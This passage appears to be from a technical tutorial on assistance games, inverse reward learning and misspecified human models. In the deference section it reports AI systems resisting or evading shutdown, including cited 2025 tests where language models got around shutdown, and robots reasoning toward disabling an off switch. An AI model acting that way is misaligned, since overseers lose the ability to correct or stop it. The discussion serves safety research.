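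Deferring to someone differs from learning from them. Suppose a robot assigns probability 0.05 to θ = 50 and serves a person who follows the Boltzmann choice model with β = 1. A veto raises that probability to 0.22, which is still below the one-third needed to make the long way better. If the robot is free to decide after hearing the veto, it will cross the laptop anyway. If it has to obey, its expected reward is 0.12 lower when it waits than when it crosses at once. Neth points out that such a robot satisfies every assumption of Good's theorem. Waiting is worse for it only because it has to obey the veto, not because it receives the information.

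### Whether deference fades as the robot learns

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on a reference website that covers AI alignment, argues that if a robot's deference comes from uncertainty, it will disappear once the robot has learned enough. The robot has an option that the basic off-switch game leaves out. It can stop the person from switching it off, gather all the evidence it can find, and then act on what it has learned. It can't resolve any uncertainty that remains, so it plans using the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, just as if its builder had given it that average as a fixed reward function. A robot that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off now.

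In the cup task, the robot has little incentive to defer if it can work out θ from the person's messages without losing reward. It then gains 0.75 without giving anyone a veto. If the person would have made mistakes with the veto, using the messages is better by 2.25ε. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their original paper, noting that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and only then decide.

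Hiding θ from the robot doesn't give it a reason to respect a veto if it believes that nothing the person does, including the veto, can reveal θ.

Whether it matters that the robot defers less over time depends on what it ends up believing. If its prior includes the person's true reward function and the evidence leads the robot to it, then by the time it stops deferring, it knows what the person wants. It will overrule them only when they are making a mistake, as a toddler might, so on this view the loss of deference is harmless.

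But a robot can become certain of something false. Suppose the builder's reward functions cover only waiting and spills, but the person vetoes crossings because they hate having a machine loom over their desk. Once the robot is confident that θ is 5, it will explain every veto as a mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips and is uncertain only about which colour people prefer. Hadfield-Menell's *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that if the model used by a robot that takes orders leaves out something the person cares about, the robot will keep taking suboptimal actions with some probability indefinitely.

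Both sides could accept much of this. Arbital grants that a prior which reliably led to the right values would solve the whole problem and make deference unnecessary as a safeguard. The two sides disagree about how much protection uncertainty gives when the prior is wrong. The objection seems right here, because an off switch is most useful when the builder has made a mistake, and a wrong prior is such a mistake. Neth adds that specifying the right prior is presumably as hard as specifying the right reward, which was the difficulty uncertainty was supposed to avoid.

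A robot still has reasons to defer for a long time. New objects and new rooms bring new unknown weights, so a household robot may never come close to learning them all. The person may also know facts about the world that the robot doesn't, such as that the desk wobbles, and a veto is then useful even if the robot knows θ exactly. But if the robot can see that the cup has a lid and the person can't, a perfectly rational person with θ = 50 may veto a crossing that they would want if they knew about the lid. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models situations like these, in which the human and the assistant each have only part of the information.

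A builder could instead program the robot to assume that people never make mistakes, so it would always expect to gain from waiting. Neth doubts that anyone would deploy such a robot for important work, since many tasks require an accurate model of how people behave, including when they mislead others or themselves.

Another approach is to reward obedience directly, but a fixed bonus for accepting a veto works only while the stakes are low. If obeying is worth 10 steps of waiting, the robot will still override the person whenever it is sure that its plan is worth more than 10. This is why Benavoli and colleagues give a shutdown command strict priority over everything else. Giving a real system that priority is harder than writing it into a utility function. They cite 2025 tests in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around a shutdown to finish a task.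 Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over other instructions.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which developers reward deference during training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown. The hope is that deference becomes a stable habit that doesn't depend on how uncertain the system is. The builder of the cup robot can more simply wire the stop button straight to the motors, so that none of the robot's actions can disable the button. But the person still has to know when to press it, and a robot that expects a veto may estimate a higher reward from setting off before anyone is looking.

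## Planning while the reward stays hidden

A robot that can watch the person, ask questions and act in any order needs a plan for how to respond to whatever the person might say or do. There are two standard ways to formulate this planning problem: one treats the person's behaviour as evidence that follows a fixed pattern, and the other treats the person as a second decision-maker who knows θ and may act to reveal it.

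### The person as a source of evidence

A **partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP)** is an MDP in which the decision-maker can't see the whole state. It adds a set of observations and the probability of each one, given the hidden state and the last action. To represent an unknown reward, the builder makes θ part of the state, which gives the cup task the 12 states mentioned earlier. The robot always knows its position, and θ never changes, so the robot only has to track its belief b(θ).

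When the person takes an action a^H in state s, the robot updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta)=\frac{\pi^H(a^H\mid s,\theta)\,b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\pi^H(a^H\mid s,\theta')\,b(\theta')}$$

Here π^H is the builder's model of the person, such as the Boltzmann choice model. It is fixed, meaning that it doesn't depend on how the robot will interpret what the person does.

The robot can then plan with its belief in place of the state. Suppose that at the counter it can take the long way, take the short way, or ask a question that costs c steps of waiting. The Bellman equation becomes

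$$V(b)=\max\Big\{-4,\;\; -2-0.1\,\mathbb{E}_b[\theta],\;\; -c+\sum_y P(y\mid b)\,V(b_y)\Big\}$$

where y is a possible answer and b_y is the belief after hearing it. V appears again in the third option because the robot may want to ask another question after the answer.

If the person always answers truthfully and asking costs half a step, the robot has three plans worth considering.

| Plan | Value if θ = 50 | Value if θ = 5 | Best when the chance that θ = 50 is |
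|---|---|---|---|
| Short way | −7 | −2.5 | Below 1/6 |
| Ask, then take the better route | −4.5 | −3 | Between 1/6 and 2/3 |
| Long way | −4 | −4 | Above 2/3 |

The value of a plan is the average of its two numbers, one for each hidden state, weighted by the robot's belief. Programs that solve POMDPs store each plan as a list of these numbers and discard any plan that is not the best under any belief.

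*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) applies this approach to software that makes a decision on a user's behalf. The hidden state is the user's utility function, and each action is either a question, which carries a penalty, or a final decision. Earlier methods selected the question with the highest immediate value. Boutilier points out that software using such a method asks nothing when no single answer could change the decision, even if several answers together would be useful.

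The cup robot can run into this problem. Suppose it gives θ = 50 a probability of 0.1, each answer is right 80% of the time, and a question costs 0.05 steps. Without asking, the robot takes the short way. If the person answers that they value the laptop, the probability rises to 0.31, which is still below the one-third needed to change the route, so one question is worth nothing. Two such answers raise it to 0.64. If the robot asks a second question whenever the first answer is yes, it gains an average of 0.138 steps from better routes and spends 0.063 on questions. (This assumes that the person's errors are independent, so the robot shouldn't just repeat the same question.)

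Planning several questions ahead takes a lot of computation when θ can be any number instead of one of two. In one of Boutilier's representations, the number of pieces that describe the belief doubles with every answer, so a belief that starts as one piece has 1,024 after ten answers. Boutilier proposes merging the pieces from time to time and approximating the value function. The software can do most of the computation in advance, for any starting belief, and then respond quickly to a user.

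### The person as a player

A fixed model of the person leaves out one thing people do, which is to act differently because they know somebody is learning from them. The assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues includes it by making the person a player. The game consists of

$$M=\big\langle S,\{A^H,A^R\},T,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\big\rangle$$

S is the set of world states, and A^H and A^R are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot. T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) is the probability of the next state given the current state and both players' actions. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward that both players receive. P₀ is the probability of each combination of starting state and θ, and γ is the discount factor. Both players know P₀ and see each other's actions, but only the human sees θ. The off-switch game in the previous section is a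 small game of this type.

The tuple assumes that the person knows θ from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) instead studies a person who is still learning which option they like.

To turn the cup task into such a game, suppose the person can communicate with the robot only through a start button, which they can press immediately or after one step. Waiting delays the cup and reduces the reward by 1, so a person who ignores what the robot might learn will never wait, whatever their θ. The robot then learns nothing and takes the long way. But the two can do better if the robot can infer something about θ from whether the person waits.

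| | θ = 50 | θ = 5 | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody waits, robot takes the long way | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Waiting means θ = 5 | −4 | −3.5 | −3.75 |
| Waiting means θ = 50 | −5 | −2.5 | −3.75 |

If waiting means θ = 5, a person who doesn't mind spills much gives up one step and gains the equivalent of getting the cup 1.5 steps sooner. The reward function has no term for teaching or learning, but the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn because they share the reward.

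A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for each player. Finding the best pair is usually extremely hard when two players have private information, because each has to reason about everything the other may have seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game is easier to solve. They imagine a coordinator who sees whatever both players can see and tells the robot which action to take. The coordinator doesn't know θ, so it gives the person a rule, such as "press now if θ is 50, wait if it is 5". The coordinator's problem is a POMDP for a single decision-maker, with |S|·|Θ| hidden states, or 12 in the cup task. In a general two-player game with private information, the hidden state would also have to include each player's history of private observations.

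Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The cup robot doesn't need to remember whether its belief came from a button press, a demonstration or a conversation.

### Why an expert demonstration can be poor teaching

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that a demonstrator does the task as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to show that a person who wants to help the robot should sometimes do the task less well than they could.

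The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

An expert who thinks only about their own two items makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5, two staples if it is below, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. If θ is 0.49, for example, they make two staples.

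| Person makes | Value of those | Robot then makes | Value of those | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

If the person makes two staples, the robot learns only that θ is below 0.5, so it plans as if θ were 0.25, the average, and makes only staples. If the person instead makes one paperclip and one staple, they give up 0.02 in reward but gain 4.1 from the robot's better choice. This works even if the robot expects an expert and knows nothing about teaching, because it concludes from seeing one of each that θ is 0.5.

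The person should stop making one of each once two paperclips followed by 90 more are worth as much as the mixed plan, at 92θ = 51. Both players therefore do best if the person makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

Computing the best demonstration exactly is impractical in larger tasks. For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose an approximation in which the person picks the run τ that maximises

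$$\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

The first term is the reward from the demonstration. The second penalises features that differ from φ_θ, the average features the robot would expect from someone with this θ. The parameter η sets how much reward the person will give up to be informative.

One experiment compared expert demonstrators with demonstrators that tried to teach the robot, using a simulated grid and 500 randomly chosen reward functions. An expert demonstrator went straight to the area with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. In one example, the teaching demonstrator visited both areas with high rewards. Teaching reduced the reward the robot later missed from 11.3 to 0.2 with three features, and from 16.1 to 4.3 with ten. The demonstrators were programs that knew exactly how the robot learned,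 so these numbers measure how much good teaching can help, not how well people teach.

### Learning first and acting later

A simpler design estimates the reward from demonstrations or comparisons, fixes it, and then solves an ordinary MDP. The office-supplies game has the same two stages. Once the person stops providing information, the robot loses nothing by planning on its average θ, for the reasons given in the previous section. Any loss comes from a demonstration that wasn't informative enough, or from discarding its belief about θ while the person could still correct it.

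Learning the reward first and acting later is wasteful when the person is present throughout, because a robot can often do something useful before it knows the whole goal. In a cooking game from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), a person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot starts with the meat because both recipes need it. If it had to identify the recipe first, it would stand idle. Learning during the task also keeps the robot from asking about things that don't affect its decisions. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) gives this as an advantage of an assistant that learns a person's reward and biases while helping.

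Malik and colleagues also compared an assistance game with a fixed model of the person. Under the fixed model, a person who wants soup may start with any soup ingredient, including one that a sandwich also needs. The robot often still can't tell which meal the person wants, and in some versions of the task it failed to complete the right recipe up to half the time. In the game's solution, the person adds tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but the robot can infer from it that the person wants a sandwich, because they would have added tomatoes if they had wanted soup. With this strategy the two always made the right meal.

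These comparisons used simulated people. The researchers' only evidence about real people was a pilot study, which they describe as very preliminary. It suggested that people do teach when working with a robot.

The best approach therefore depends on the person's part in the task. Learning first is reasonable if the person won't be there when the robot works, or if one learned reward must serve many tasks. A POMDP with a fixed model suits a robot that works among people who mostly ignore it, especially if the builder has recordings of how they behave. An assistance game is worth the extra trouble when the same person uses the robot repeatedly and can see what it has learned.

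### Making the calculation smaller

The coordinator's POMDP has few hidden states but a great many actions. Each action consists of a choice for the robot and a complete rule for the person, which gives

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\cdot|A^R|$$

possibilities. In the start-button game this is 2² × 2 = 8. With 20 possible values of θ instead of two, it is about two million.

Malik and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that the person knows θ. Let σ be a plan for the robot, with an action a^R for now and a follow-up plan v(a^H) for each thing the person might do. If s is a hidden state, which includes θ, the value of the plan is

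$$\alpha_\sigma(s)=R(s)+\gamma\,\max_{a^H}\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

The maximum inside the equation represents the person's choice. In the start-button game, suppose the robot plans to take the short way if the person waits and the long way if they don't. A person with θ = 5 then gets −3.5 by waiting and −4 by pressing at once, so they will wait. A person with θ = 50 gets −8 by waiting and −4 by pressing at once, so they will press. The planner doesn't have to evaluate the other three rules, and it chooses among only |A^R| actions at each step. Malik and colleagues proved that the answer is still optimal.

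The same method works for a person who makes mistakes. The planner replaces the maximum with an average over the person's likely actions, using the Boltzmann choice model or any other model in which choices depend on the value of each action. These values account for the robot's planned response, so the person can still teach, though less reliably.

With two ingredients, the time to find the best policy in the cooking game fell dramatically.

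| Possible recipes | Standard method | With the new update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far more than the six recipes above. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. θ is the whole target house, on a grid of 1,100 positions with ten types of block. The reward is +1 each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and −1 for every mistake.

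Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error, but it learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong, and the shared reward also depended on what the simulated person did, so the easiest thing to learn from the data was to avoid building. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little. But they warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

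Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal separately from learning how to act. A neural network takes the history of the game as input and produces four outputs: a suggested action, an estimate of future return, the person's likely next action, and the probability of each type of block at each position. These block probabilities serve as an approximate belief about θ, so the algorithm doesn't have to list the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. It uses the network's predictions to simulate possible futures before it acts, then trains the network on what happened.

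The table shows the results on houses that the assistants had not seen in training, with the same simulated person in every row.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The choice of simulated person matters too. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people, using recordings of five real people. After five minutes working alone, the real people had completed 42% of a house. Simulated people that had learned by maximising the reward had completed at least 96%, and one that imitated the recordings had completed only 17%. Laidlaw and colleagues chose one that combined imitation with planning and completed 44%.

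To test the resulting assistant, people built the same house alone and with different helpers. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated the assistant's helpfulness 3.1 on average, against 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for a program trained to imitate one. With its help, they also needed significantly fewer building actions than when they worked alone. Some were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the other wrong ones itself.

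This is good evidence that a robot can plan with an enormous number of possible goals. It is weaker evidence for the assistance game as a model of teaching. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the problem as an assistance game, but the simulated person's policy stayed fixed while the assistant trained, so their algorithm solves a POMDP instead. They also gave each participant a target house, which is easier to help with than a house that somebody is still designing.

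### Agreeing on what a signal means

Faster algorithms don't ensure that the person and the robot follow the same convention, a problem already present in the start-button game. Waiting can mean θ = 5 or θ = 50, and if the two values are equally likely, either convention works equally well. If the person waits to indicate θ = 5 but the robot takes this to mean θ = 50, the person gets −5. Under the same mismatch, a person with θ = 50 presses at once, the robot crosses the laptop, and the person gets −7. In either case, the person would have done better with a robot that ignored the button, getting −4.

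Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the best pair of policies represents only what the players could achieve with perfect coordination beforehand. In a 2021 thesis, Hadfield-Menell found the same problem in a task where a person helps a robot choose among options while the person is still learning which is best. Treating the person's actions purely as messages can give the best possible results, or arbitrarily bad ones if the robot decodes the messages differently than the person intended.

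A shared prior is supposed to help with this, because both players can then calculate the same solution. When θ = 50 is more likely than not, waiting should mean θ = 5, so that the more common type of person doesn't have to wait. When θ = 50 is less likely, the opposite convention is better. But suppose the robot gives θ = 50 a probability of 0.4, and the person thinks the robot gives it 0.6. Each correctly calculates the best convention from their own number, but they end up with opposite conventions. Real people have no obvious way to know a robot's prior this accurately.

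Two papers from July 2026 address the coordination problem. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) derives the convention from how a person would behave alone. In its example, a person and a robot take turns adding two blocks to a stack of two. One target shape needs both added blocks at the side. The other, taller shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

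Suppose the robot assumes that the person acts as though alone, and starts with a probability b for the side shape. A person who wants the side shape always puts a block at the side, and one who wants the tall shape does so half the time. After seeing a block at the side, the robot's probability for the side shape is

$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If b is 0.2, this is only a third, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. Starting on top would have been wrong for the side shape anyway. So whenever b is below a third, a person who wants the side shape can't get it, however rationally they behave.

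The solution takes one more round of reasoning. A person who anticipates this robot and wants the tall shape should put their block on top, because that makes the robot slightly more likely to respond correctly. A robot that expects such a person can conclude that a block at the side means the side shape. The person loses no reward by signalling this way, because both placements were equally good for the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this single round gives an optimal solution to the whole game whenever it assigns every goal its own signals and using them loses no reward. Their algorithm checks these conditions and runs in time proportional to |Θ| × |A^H| × |A^R|.

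The start-button game fails the test because waiting uses up a step and both types of person would behave identically if they were alone, so their behaviour doesn't show which convention to use. The proof also assumes an almost perfectly rational person. In the block example, the advantage of the more informative placement can be so small that a real person might not notice it.

The other approach is to let the players find a convention through repetition. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, consider T rounds in which the person sees that round's θ and acts, the assistant responds to the action, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. They measure success by **assistance regret**:

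$$\alpha\,\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^t,\pi_A^t;\theta_t)$$

The first sum is the total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, and the second is the total the players received. For α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms whose regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). The person's algorithm rarely changes its policy, which gives the assistant's algorithm time to adapt. If the players start with a shared codebook that maps sequences of the person's actions to policies for the assistant, regret grows only as about √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is 0.01 with the codebook and 0.1 without it.

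These shortfalls are measured from 63% of the best possible reward. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP = NP, which would mean fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

A guarantee of 63% can be weak. In the cup task at even odds, we can rescale the expected returns so that −7 becomes 0 and −2.5 becomes 1. If the person could signal θ without losing any reward, the best pair of policies would average 0.83, and 63% of that is 0.53. A robot that ignores the person and always takes the long way does better, with 0.67. The algorithms may do much better than their guarantee in practice, but they also require the assistant to see its reward after every round and the person to follow an algorithm.

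With only two routes, the builder can avoid the coordination problem by replacing the start button with two buttons, each labelled with a route. Labelling every option becomes less practical as the number of possible goals grows, and is impossible with 10⁴⁰⁰ houses.

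## How wrong assumptions about the person mislead the robot

By pressing a labelled button, a person shows the robot which route they want, but not why. A robot that infers θ from behaviour has to use its model of the person to work out the reason, and if that model is wrong, more evidence can make the robot more confident in a wrong answer.

### A missing feature

Suppose a person doesn't much mind spills (θ = 5) but takes the long way because a cat is asleep beside the laptop. The robot's reward function has weights only for steps and spills. If it starts with even odds and assumes β = 1, each long trip multiplies the odds that θ = 50 by 5.2, so three trips raise the probability to 99.3%. If the cat then moves to the long way, the robot will carry cups past it to avoid spills that the person doesn't much mind.

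Keeping a full probability distribution over θ doesn't prevent this, because the distribution covers only the reasons the builder thought of. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose that the robot infer β together with θ:

$$b'(\theta,\beta)\;\propto\;P(\text{behaviour}\mid\theta,\beta)\,b(\theta,\beta)$$

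If some θ explains the person's behaviour, a high β fits best for that θ. If none does, the best-fitting β is low for every θ, because the person seems to be choosing at random.

Suppose the cat is there on five days out of ten, and the person takes the long way on exactly those days. With β fixed at 1, the robot becomes 99.7% sure that θ is 5. That happens to be true, but the robot will disturb the cat whenever it is there. If the robot also infers β, the best value is 0 for both values of θ, from which the builder can tell that the model is missing something.

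Bobu and colleagues tried this with 12 people who guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to a high β for the correct weights. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the model had no feature for, β was low for every set of weights.

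The test failed when the person stood in a different place. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred from them that the laptop mattered. A cat that sleeps beside the laptop every day causes the same problem, because θ = 50 then explains the behaviour very well.

A low β can also wrongly suggest that the model is missing a feature. One feature in the model gave the best score to a path that went straight down to the table and stayed there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. Single demonstrations therefore looked unreliable, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to infer the right weights clearly.

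When a person physically corrects the robot, it compares their push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Someone who turns a tilted cup upright may also move the arm towards the table, but with a much larger push than that movement needed, so the push was probably about something else. The less likely it is that the push concerned a feature the robot knows, the more the robot shrinks its usual update.

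In a further study with 12 people, this robot came closer to the desired behaviour than one with a fixed β when people corrected a feature outside its model (p = 0.001). When they corrected a feature in its model, the difference was not significant. The method prevents false conclusions about the table, but the robot still doesn't learn to hold the cup upright. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier paper on the method, says that a robot should ideally identify the missing feature as well.

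### Overrating how reliably people choose

Suppose a person with θ = 50 chooses so unreliably (β = 0.1) that they take the long way on only 57 of 100 trips. A robot that assumes β = 1 and considers only θ = 5 and θ = 50 will then favour θ = 5 by odds of more than a trillion to one.

This happens because Bayes' rule compares only the hypotheses the robot was given. With β = 1, a person with θ = 50 should take the short way on about 5 trips in 100, so 43 short trips would be almost impossible. A person with θ = 5 should take the long way on about 18 trips in 100, so 57 long trips would also be very unlikely, but less so, and the robot favours θ = 5. The builder can notice the error by comparing the 18 long trips that θ = 5 predicts with the 57 that occurred.

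Having the robot infer β as well as θ corrects the mistake, because under the Boltzmann choice model nobody with θ = 5 takes the long way more than half the time, whatever their β. Adding more values of θ while keeping β fixed at 1 helps less. The robot then settles on θ = 23, which gives the right route here. But if the cup were half as likely to spill, the robot would carry it over the laptop, which this person wouldn't want.

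People also make systematic mistakes. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated biased people by changing parts of the Bellman equation, such as lowering the discount factor to represent short-sightedness or raising the probability of good outcomes to represent optimism. When the robot assumed these people's mistakes were random, its conclusions about their preferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. It did better when it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength.

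A robot that accurately models a person's bias could even learn more from that person than from a rational one. In one driving example, a rational driver merges the same way whether or not they like speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they like speed, which reveals the preference. A builder studying real people does not know their biases exactly, as Chan and colleagues did with their simulated people.

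### Mistaken beliefs about the robot

People approve or reject a route based on what they expect to happen. Suppose someone with θ = 50 thinks the robot has a 2% chance of spilling over the laptop, but the real chance is 10%. They expect a penalty of 1 and approve the short way. A robot that assumes they know the real risk will conclude that θ is about 10, since 0.1 × 10 is also 1. It will then take the short way, which is worth −7 to this person, even though the long way is worth −4.

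*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) presents a method that infers a person's reward and beliefs together from their ratings of a robot's behaviour. Gong and Zhang first tested it on a simulated person who thought the robot's "up" and "down" commands were reversed. The error in the learned reward was 12.2, compared with 26.7 for a version that assumed the person's beliefs were correct.

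They then ran an online study in which people saw a robot fetching coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella kept the robot dry but could make it spill the coffee. Some participants saw a humanoid robot, and others saw a mobile robot without a human shape.

| Average answer, from 1 to 5 | Humanoid | Mobile robot |
|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill with the umbrella? | 3.58 | 2.92 |
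| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 3.67 | 2.83 |

The researchers had in fact made the humanoid less likely to spill. From ratings of seven runs, their method correctly inferred that people cared more about the humanoid getting wet. The version that assumed people's beliefs were accurate inferred the opposite. With only 12 valid responses per robot, the study can't show how common such errors are, but it shows that a mistaken belief can reverse an inferred preference.

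Adding beliefs to the model creates another ambiguity, as Gong and Zhang acknowledge. In the cup task, a person who thinks the risk of a spill is 2% and has θ = 50 behaves the same as one who thinks it is 10% and has θ = 10. The builder can ask people how often they think the robot spills, or show them its record. If their ratings change after they see the record, the earlier ratings probably reflected a mistaken belief.

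### People who weigh risks unevenly

Someone may know that the risk is 10% and still give it more weight than that. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles, people overweight rare outcomes and feel losses more strongly than gains. One formula for the weight that a person gives to a probability p is

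$$w(p)=\exp\!\big(-(-\ln p)^{\delta}\big)$$

With δ = 0.69, a 0.1 chance gets a weight of 0.17 and a 0.01 chance a weight of 0.057. Suppose a person has θ = 15 and weighs the chance of a spill this way.

| Chance of a spill | Extra steps they would wait to avoid it | θ inferred by a robot that assumes w(p) = p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 85 |

This person takes the long way, even though the short way has the higher expected reward when θ is 15. If a builder repeats the trade-off question with different probabilities, as suggested earlier for hand-written rewards, the inferred θ will rise as the risk falls.

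Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, compared two learning programs in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. Simulated users stated preferences between movements with uncertain outcomes. One program assumed that users averaged over the outcomes, and the other inferred how users weighed risk along with the reward weights. The second program chose much better movements when users followed prospect theory, and it kept improving with more data. The first did better when users simply averaged, because it had less to learn. They ran each comparison five times and tested no real people, so it is unclear which program would suit actual users.

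Even with the correct model, the builder must decide whether the person's extra weight on small risks is a mistake or their dread of those risks is part of what they care about, because both accounts predict the same choices. If it is a mistake, the robot should take the short way, because θ is 15. Otherwise, it should take the long way.

### Whether behaviour can separate preferences from mistakes

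Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which is any process, sensible or not, that turns the reward function into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. At least three pairs of planner and reward function fit a person who always takes the long way.

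| What the person wants | How they plan |
|---|---|
| A dry laptop | They choose the best route for what they want |
| A wet laptop | They choose the worst route for what they want |
| Nothing in particular | They take the long way whatever they want |

Watching the person in a new situation can resolve some of the ambiguities described earlier, but not this one, because whatever policy the person has, in any situation, there are pairs like these that fit it equally well.

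Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra characters of code, so "wants a wet laptop and plans backwards" is almost as simple as the sensible explanation. The third explanation is probably simpler than both, because a realistic account of human biases is long. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

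The robot therefore needs some assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which it can't learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these **normative assumptions** and hope that a few will be enough. A later post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that they can be simple. Gong and Zhang add that the impossibility result depends on assuming nothing about how the person plans. If the builder assumes that people plan sensibly from possibly false beliefs, the robot can no longer explain away just any behaviour, though some ambiguity remains.

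Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate the assumptions must be. They require, roughly, that once a rise in a reward parameter has made an option less attractive, a further rise doesn't make it attractive again. If θ\* is the true parameter and θ̃ the inferred one, they proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

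D_KL measures how far the person's real choice probabilities π\* are from the robot's model π̃, and c measures how sharply the choices distinguish between values of θ. A small error in the model then causes a limited error in the inferred θ. For example, if a person with θ = 50 has β = 1 and the robot assumes 0.8, the robot eventually infers θ = 57.5, which gives the same best route. Errors were also small in tests with simulated biases and with recordings of real people.

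Hong and colleagues proved that, without the requirement, a tiny error in the model of the person can lead to an enormous error in the inferred reward. Their example depends on the person departing from the model at exactly the actions the robot observed, which is unlikely. Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic about mild errors, largely because they allow almost any reward function, as in their result on discount factors, whereas Hong and colleagues assume a list of parameters with one true setting that the data can identify.

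A builder whose reward function has a few well-chosen weights is closer to the situation that Hong and colleagues describe, so modest assumptions about people can be quite useful. But the reassuring theorem doesn't cover a reward function that leaves out something the person cares about, such as a cat. The builder also can't use it to determine whether a person's dread of a small risk is a mistake.

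### Preferences that change

Suppose a person buys a waterproof laptop, and θ falls from 50 to 5. If the robot has already seen ten long trips and treats θ as fixed, it needs to see seven short trips in a row before it changes its own route. If it instead allows a 1% chance that θ changes between trips, two short trips are enough. A builder can check for such a change by testing whether the model fits recent behaviour worse than older behaviour.

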